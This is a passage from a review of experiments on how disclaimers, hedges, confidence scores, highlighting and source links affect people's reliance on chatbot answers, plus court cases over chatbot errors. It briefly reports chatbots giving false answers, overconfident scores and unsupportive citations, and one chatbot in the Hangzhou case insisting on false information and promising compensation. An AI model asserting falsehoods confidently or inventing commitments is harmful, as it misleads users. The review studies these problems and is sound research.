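A lower sum of overreliance and underreliance means people were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Accepting advice at random would give a sum of about 100%, and people who saw the plain advice did only slightly better. All three changes came with less overreliance. The disclaimer also came with less underreliance, while highlighting and implicit answers came with more.

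This is the best result for a disclaimer in any of the four studies, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, which was barely statistically significant. It was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer also had no detectable effect on how many logic questions people ultimately got right.

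The disclaimer didn't clearly help with the jars. The share of people who adopted the advice almost completely fell from 32% to 21% when the advice was worse than their own guess, and from 47% to 39% when it was better, though the second drop could be due to chance. Leaving the answer implicit had a larger downside. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. Many people apparently didn't bother to do the last step of the calculation.

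People also judged their own decisions poorly on the logic questions. Their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen well, though among the individual groups this difference was clear only in the one that saw highlighting. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, because confidence among those who switched to the chatbot's answer rose less when that answer was wrong.

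### Why the results differ

Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely assess the truth of what they hear unless something prompts them. Nahar and colleagues asked their participants about accuracy 18 times, so the warning reached people who were already looking for errors. A medical student choosing a diagnosis or a customer looking for a refund policy is trying to get something done, which is a different task from judging whether a statement is true.

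Having a task to complete can't be the whole explanation, because Bo and colleagues' participants had one too, and the disclaimer may have helped them on the logic questions. A warning may help only when people already have what they need to find the error. Most people know enough about the sun to doubt that it is neon green, once they think about it, and everything needed to solve a logic question is on the page. But nobody can count the hidden chickpeas in a photograph, and few readers know enough economics to notice that a professor and a conference are imaginary. Spearing and colleagues similarly suggest that source warnings may work best on people with moderate knowledge of the subject. No one has tested this by giving the same warning to people with different levels of knowledge.

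The comparison groups may also have known about errors already. Anyone who had used ChatGPT had probably seen its notice many times before the experiment, so Kıyak and colleagues may only have compared students who had just seen it again with students who hadn't. Such an experiment measures the effect of one more reminder, and it could show no effect even if first learning about hallucinations had made people much more careful.

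Repetition may also weaken a warning. Bo and colleagues raise the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a notice on every answer is a false alarm 19 times out of 20. This is plausible, but none of the four studies tested it. Bo and colleagues' participants saw only four pieces of advice, and participants in the other studies finished in one sitting. If warnings do lose their effect with repetition, the studies probably overstate how well they work over months of ordinary use.

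Companies can also undermine their own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies that post disclaimers often advertise the same systems as reliable, which encourages people to treat the answers as already checked.

The most basic limitation of a general warning is that it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show people which ones to doubt. It can prompt them to use whatever clues they already have. If they have none, it can only make them accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

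Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a notice makes people reject an extra 10% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones. If half of 100 answers are wrong, people accept 5 fewer wrong answers and 2.5 fewer right ones, which looks worthwhile. If only 5 of the 100 are wrong, they accept 0.5 fewer wrong answers and 4.75 fewer right ones. The notice is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 9.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Half of the advice on Bo and colleagues' logic questions was wrong, as were two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' study. A warning that looks useful under those conditions could do more harm than good with a much more accurate chatbot.

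### What the studies didn't measure

A warning is supposed to make people skeptical, so that they check more answers and rely on fewer wrong ones. If reliance doesn't change, the warning may have failed at any of these steps. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. They classify only two as examining skepticism and six as examining verification, and they classify the studies by Kıyak, Spearing and Bo and their colleagues as examining only reliance.

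That leaves two explanations for the medical students' results. They may have overlooked the notice, or they may have thought harder about the advice and still reached the same decision. Their written comments weakly support the second explanation. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who were shown the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

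A warning worked most clearly in Nahar and colleagues' study, whose accuracy ratings are closer to a measure of skepticism. The four results would be consistent if warnings made people a little more skeptical without changing much of what they do. To test this, researchers would need to record the same people's doubts, checks and decisions separately.

Checking was also difficult or impossible in some of these experiments. Bo and colleagues showed people a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice, but also asked them not to consult outside sources. These participants spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no disclaimer. A notice might have more effect on people who can use a search engine, but nobody has yet tested the standard notice by recording whether people look things up.

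### The case for keeping warnings

A general warning can be worth including even if it helps few people, because it is easy to add and takes a second to read. Developers can add one sentence to every answer without knowing which answers are wrong. None of the four studies found clear evidence that a short notice made people reject more good answers. In Bo and colleagues' study, people found the advice less helpful with the disclaimer, but they didn't rate it as significantly less accurate.

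General warnings probably help newcomers most, because daily users already know that a chatbot can invent a source. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best for new users and short interactions, such as occasional sessions with a tutoring chatbot, and cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on wrong guidance. But none of the four main studies reports separate results for people who had never used a chatbot, so the benefit to newcomers remains a reasonable guess.

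Warnings might also stay effective for longer if they appeared less often. Bo and colleagues suggest varying them within a conversation, or showing them only where errors are especially common. However, developers seem to have cut back on warnings even for medical questions. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to AI models from several developers, including OpenAI and Google. Only about 1% of the 2025 models' answers to medical questions included a statement that the chatbot wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as such a statement, so some of the other answers may still have encouraged users to check.

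### Who is responsible after a warning?

A warning can matter in court even if it doesn't change what users do. The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

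Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosing the risk of errors gives organisations only limited protection. But the decision doesn't mention any warning about errors, so the tribunal never considered what difference one would have made. It's also unclear whether the chatbot was a language model, because Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and a prominent warning might have made that harder.

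A German court has since reached a similar conclusion about a company's own chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which the chatbot on a beauty clinic's website wrongly called two doctors specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, though it allowed an appeal.

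Warnings have helped companies that offer general-purpose chatbots defend themselves in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a US radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been involved in embezzlement. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three independent reasons. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the court pointed to the repeated disclaimers the journalist had received and his past experience of ChatGPT making things up.

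In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China also counted a developer's warnings in its favor. The developer's chatbot had given a man false information about a university campus when he asked about admissions. It insisted that the information was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. The court found that the developer had taken reasonable care, partly because it had prominently warned users that answers might be inaccurate, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court added that chatbots need more explicit warnings when they answer questions that affect people's safety or property.

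Neither user was fooled for long. The journalist found within about 90 minutes that the embezzlement story was false and never published it, while the man in Hangzhou tried to correct the chatbot during the conversation and couldn't show any actual loss. So neither court had to decide what happens when someone sees the notice, believes the answer anyway and loses money. Judging by the experiments, many people will be in that position.

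## Which signals help people rely on the right answers?

Some signals, such as "I'm not sure" or a link to a source, are tied to a particular answer. Unlike a general warning, they can appear more often on wrong answers or lead people to evidence. They help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Links to good sources have the best evidence of helping so far, but people who saw them still followed most of the wrong answers.

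### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, that was right on four of the questions. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges, and the fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

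The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The bottom row shows how often people without the AI gave the AI's answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
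| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |
| No AI | 78% | 35% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. Even so, hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, probably because they prompted some people to look for evidence. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

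People in the first-person group got 73% of the questions right overall, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. The impersonal group got 68%, and its lead over the group with no hedges could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first-person wording works better. But the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answers that contained it. The first-person hedge seems to have made people more careful with every answer, including those without a hedge, much as a general warning would. The breakdown into right and wrong answers was exploratory, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

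People without the AI did as well as any group, with 74% right. Nearly all of them searched the web, while only about a fifth of the people who saw unhedged AI answers said they did. The AI was wrong half the time, so its answers were a poor substitute for a search.

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mostly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues' results for wording that matched the model's confidence are consistent with this. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and puts a first-person hedge on 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If each hedge had the same effect as in the table, people would accept about 3 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones per 1,000 answers. If every answer had a hedge, they would accept about 4 fewer wrong answers and 29 fewer right ones.

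The first-person hedges also lowered people's average rating of how keen they were to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. This gives companies a reason to avoid such hedges even where they help.

### Uncertainty for a whole answer or for part of it

A long answer can contain claims that deserve very different levels of confidence, so one hedge at the start may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three more detailed displays, using similar medical questions and answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them right. The 192 participants were split equally between four groups:

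- One group saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer.
- Another saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- A third saw the answer with its most uncertain words shaded red.
- The last group saw the answer alone.

None of the displays made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions people got right |
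|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Percentage for each claim | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

People who saw shaded words accepted more answers overall than people who saw the answer alone (73% against 67%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-by-word cues reassure people. If doubtful words are marked in red, the rest of the text may look approved.

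Also, the shading shows the probability that the model gave each word, not whether the claim is true. A word with a probability of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 30%. If a model gives "large" and "big" similar probabilities, the word it picks will look uncertain even when the sentence is true with either one. A model can also give a very high probability to a false date.

The diagram instead led people to check less. Those who saw it opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw only the answer, and they also ran fewer web searches. They didn't accept more wrong answers, perhaps because checking had helped little on such hard questions. One participant described searching carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

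More reliable confidence scores might have produced better results. GPT-4o-mini generated the percentages for the first two displays, and the researchers deliberately kept its often overconfident scores because real systems produce them too. The experiment is therefore a fair test of showing people a chatbot's existing confidence, but it provides little evidence about what reliable scores could do.

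### What people think "confidence" means

An accurate confidence score can still mislead people, because they may disagree about what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about medication. Some thought the score was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

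These readings call for very different behaviour. If 85% is the chance that an answer is right, about one such answer in seven will be wrong. If it means that 85% of the claims in each answer are right, almost every long answer will contain an error. If it means that the AI has already verified the answer, users have little reason to check it again. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but a company that displays a percentage without explaining it should expect some users to misread it.

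Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Fourteen said they always verify chatbots' answers and 39 said they never do, leaving about 95% who do so some of the time. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said online. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

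Respondents most often checked answers to confirm the facts for themselves (59%) or before sharing them (52%), and 39% said they check when the subject is important. Most wanted to know when a chatbot isn't confident, both for health questions (79%) and for everyday ones such as recipes (59%). Yet they rarely asked for this information, and asking may not help, because chatbots can be overconfident when asked how sure they are.

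The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

People saw either nothing below the answer or one of five indicators: a label saying high or low confidence, a more prominent version of that label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right.

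Before learning which answers were right, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings are normally distributed, a right answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one only about 55% of the time. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. The confidence levels were assigned at random, but they changed ratings about as much as correctness did, and their effect was similar for right and wrong answers.

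The type of indicator had little effect on trust. Most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages led to slightly less trust than labels or source icons. No indicator detectably raised or lowered trust compared with showing none.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. The lack of a difference at this stage shouldn't count against the indicators, because someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs a hint, but their small effects before the reveal are more discouraging.

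Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more when the chatbot had expressed high confidence, so they recommend cautious indicators. Part of that larger fall, though, was the loss of the extra trust that the high-confidence signal had created. They also suggest that indicators were less effective on medical questions, but they detected no difference between topics in how much the confidence level affected perceived accuracy.

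People in this experiment had no decision to make and nothing to lose, and saw only one screenshot. They may have paid more attention to the plant or the dose than to a small label underneath. The experiment measured their impressions, so it can't show how often they would have acted on the wrong dose.

### Highlighting doubtful text or hiding it

Highlighting may work better when it marks something that people can act on. In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, programmers finished their tasks faster when the code they would probably need to edit was highlighted. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted uncertain parts of a model's answers in a search task, and Kim and colleagues cite that experiment as promising evidence for telling users about uncertainty. But in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people with highlighting rejected more right answers as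 well as accepting fewer wrong ones.

A developer who can identify doubtful text could also remove it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this with 148 IBM employees, who imagined they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each read four biographies by ChatGPT, in which human annotators had found 43% of the claims false. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

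| What people saw | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The original biography | 78% |
| False claims highlighted in orange | 66% |
| True claims highlighted in blue | 78% |
| False claims removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% |
| False claims made vague | 90% |

A language model might make a claim vague by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". The researchers then corrected its rewrites by hand.

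Removing false claims or making them vague led to better judgements than highlighting them. Neither was detectably better than leaving the biography unchanged, because the groups were small. People also trusted the system more when it hid the false claims, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average compared with 3.2. The extra trust was justified because the biographies no longer contained the errors.

Surprisingly, highlighting the false claims didn't help. Scores were lower than with the original version, and people opened Wikipedia for 37% of the biographies rather than 58%, but neither difference was statistically clear. If people did check less, perhaps they thought the highlighting made it unnecessary.

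Do and Geyer hid false claims that people had already identified, an advantage that real chatbots lack. The average biography had about 15 false claims and 19 true ones. A detector about as accurate as Yona and colleagues describe might remove 70% of the false claims and 25% of the true ones, leaving about 4 false claims and 14 true ones. The text would be much more accurate, but it would lose about 5 true claims, and readers who thought the system had removed all the mistakes might find the remaining ones more convincing.

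The test was also easier for people whose biographies had the false claims removed. They judged a false statement that their version didn't contain, while other participants had just read it in theirs. Removing false claims benefits readers by keeping them from being misled, but it doesn't mean that they became better at judging text.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. The researchers then had them try the questions again and suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

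Participants reached the right answer 11 times across the two rounds despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. The researchers therefore tested the effect of sources in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

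| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without other signals to guide them, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

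Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Acceptance of right answers rose by 6 points with sources, which could be due to chance, but the two effects clearly differed. Sources are the only signal here that lowered acceptance of wrong answers without any sign of lowering acceptance of right ones.

The best combination depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same as in the table, they would get more questions right with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone whenever the chatbot was right more than 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of the questions right with both, 72% with an explanation alone and 69% with sources alone. Since a good chatbot is usually right, anything that makes people believe it more will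 tend to improve their average score. But they would also accept more of its wrong answers, which matters if one mistake can do serious harm.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still followed its answer 63% of the time, but they got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% when they left the sources unopened. They also took about twice as long when they opened a source. People who choose to open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

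Although sources helped some people find the chatbot's mistakes, they also raised people's confidence in their final answers when the chatbot was wrong. For answers without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible just because it had links.

Contradictions within an explanation were another useful clue. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't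 test whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

More people may read the evidence if it is next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

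In an early trial of that experiment, people focused so much on the evidence that they largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task and added a time limit so that people would consider the AI's answer. Someone who reads all the evidence first may not need that answer, but will also save less time by using it. Since every group had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance.

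### Citations that don't support the answer

The sources in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Everyday citations are less dependable. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support its answers, and evidence that a citation can increase trust even if it is irrelevant. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed a chatbot's links to websites that were fake or didn't exist.

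Sohn and colleagues ran a pilot in which some quiz answers had a supporting citation and others had a working link to an unrelated page. When people opened the link, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. They opened 70% of the citations when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't, so combining a hedge with a citation may help people rely on the right answers.

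This is very weak evidence because only six people took part. The figures also imply that, when people didn't open the citations, they accepted nearly all the answers with unrelated citations but only about 62% of those with supporting ones. This difference is odd because people couldn't have known which citations were unrelated without opening them.

A bad citation also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Half of the chatbot's answers in the pilot were right. If half were also right in the cases where people opened an unrelated citation, people rejected at least two-thirds of the right answers in those cases. Rejecting an unsupported answer can be sensible, but looking for a better source is safer.

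### Knowing a model's weaknesses and answering first

Another method is to describe an AI's typical errors to people before they see an answer, as Cabrera and colleagues did. Such descriptions would be most useful for weaknesses that are specific and easy to recognise. For instance, voters who learned that chatbots answer election questions less reliably in Spanish than in English would know to check more of the Spanish answers. Rejecting all of them would be a mistake, though, since more than half were accurate and complete in de la Fuente and colleagues' test. Developers would need to update the descriptions whenever they changed a model.

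Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Warren and colleagues describe a version in which people have to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* in 2021, before today's chatbots, that the technique can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making.

Answering first is far from a complete solution. In experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, all participants answered first, and many still switched to wrong answers. Answering first probably helps most when people know enough to reach a reasonable answer on their own.

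Answering first also takes time on every question, including those the chatbot gets right. If it takes 30 seconds and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user spends ten minutes for each wrong answer that the extra step might help catch. That could be worthwhile for a doctor making a diagnosis, but someone who wants to know how often to water a snake plant is more likely to find it annoying and use a different chatbot.

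### How the signals compare

The table compares each signal with showing the answer alone, unless it says otherwise. Changes are in percentage points.

| Signal | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, compared with unhedged answers in the same group | Accepted 8 points less often | Accepted 3 points less often | Limited: exploratory analysis, with hedges placed at random |
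| Impersonal hedge, compared with unhedged answers in the same group | Accepted 15 points less often | Accepted 12 points less often | Limited: same experiment |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | People were less confident in them relative to right answers | People were more confident in them relative to wrong answers | Moderate for judgement; no gain in people's own accuracy |
| One percentage for the whole answer | No detectable change | No detectable change | Limited: 48 people per group and unreliable scores |
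| A percentage for each claim | No detectable change, but less checking | No detectable change | Limited: same experiment |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Accepted more often in one experiment, less in another | Accepted more often in one experiment, less in another | Conflicting |
| Removing false claims or making them vague | More correct judgements overall than with highlighting | No detectable change in rejection of true statements | Limited: human annotators had found the false claims |
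| Explanation | Accepted 5 points more often | Accepted 11 points more often | Fairly strong: consistent with earlier research |
| Links to good sources | Accepted 10 points less often | Accepted 6 points more often, possibly by chance | Moderate: one preregistered experiment with 308 people |
| Contradiction in the explanation, compared with a consistent one | Accepted 14 points less often | Not tested | Limited: only three questions |
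| Unrelated citation, once opened | Accepted less often overall, with no separate figure | Accepted less often overall, with no separate figure | Very weak: six people |
| Description of where the model fails | People detected more errors | More appropriate reliance overall | Promising in three tasks, but hard to apply to a general chatbot |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Can reduce acceptance | Unclear | Limited for chatbots: the main study predates them |
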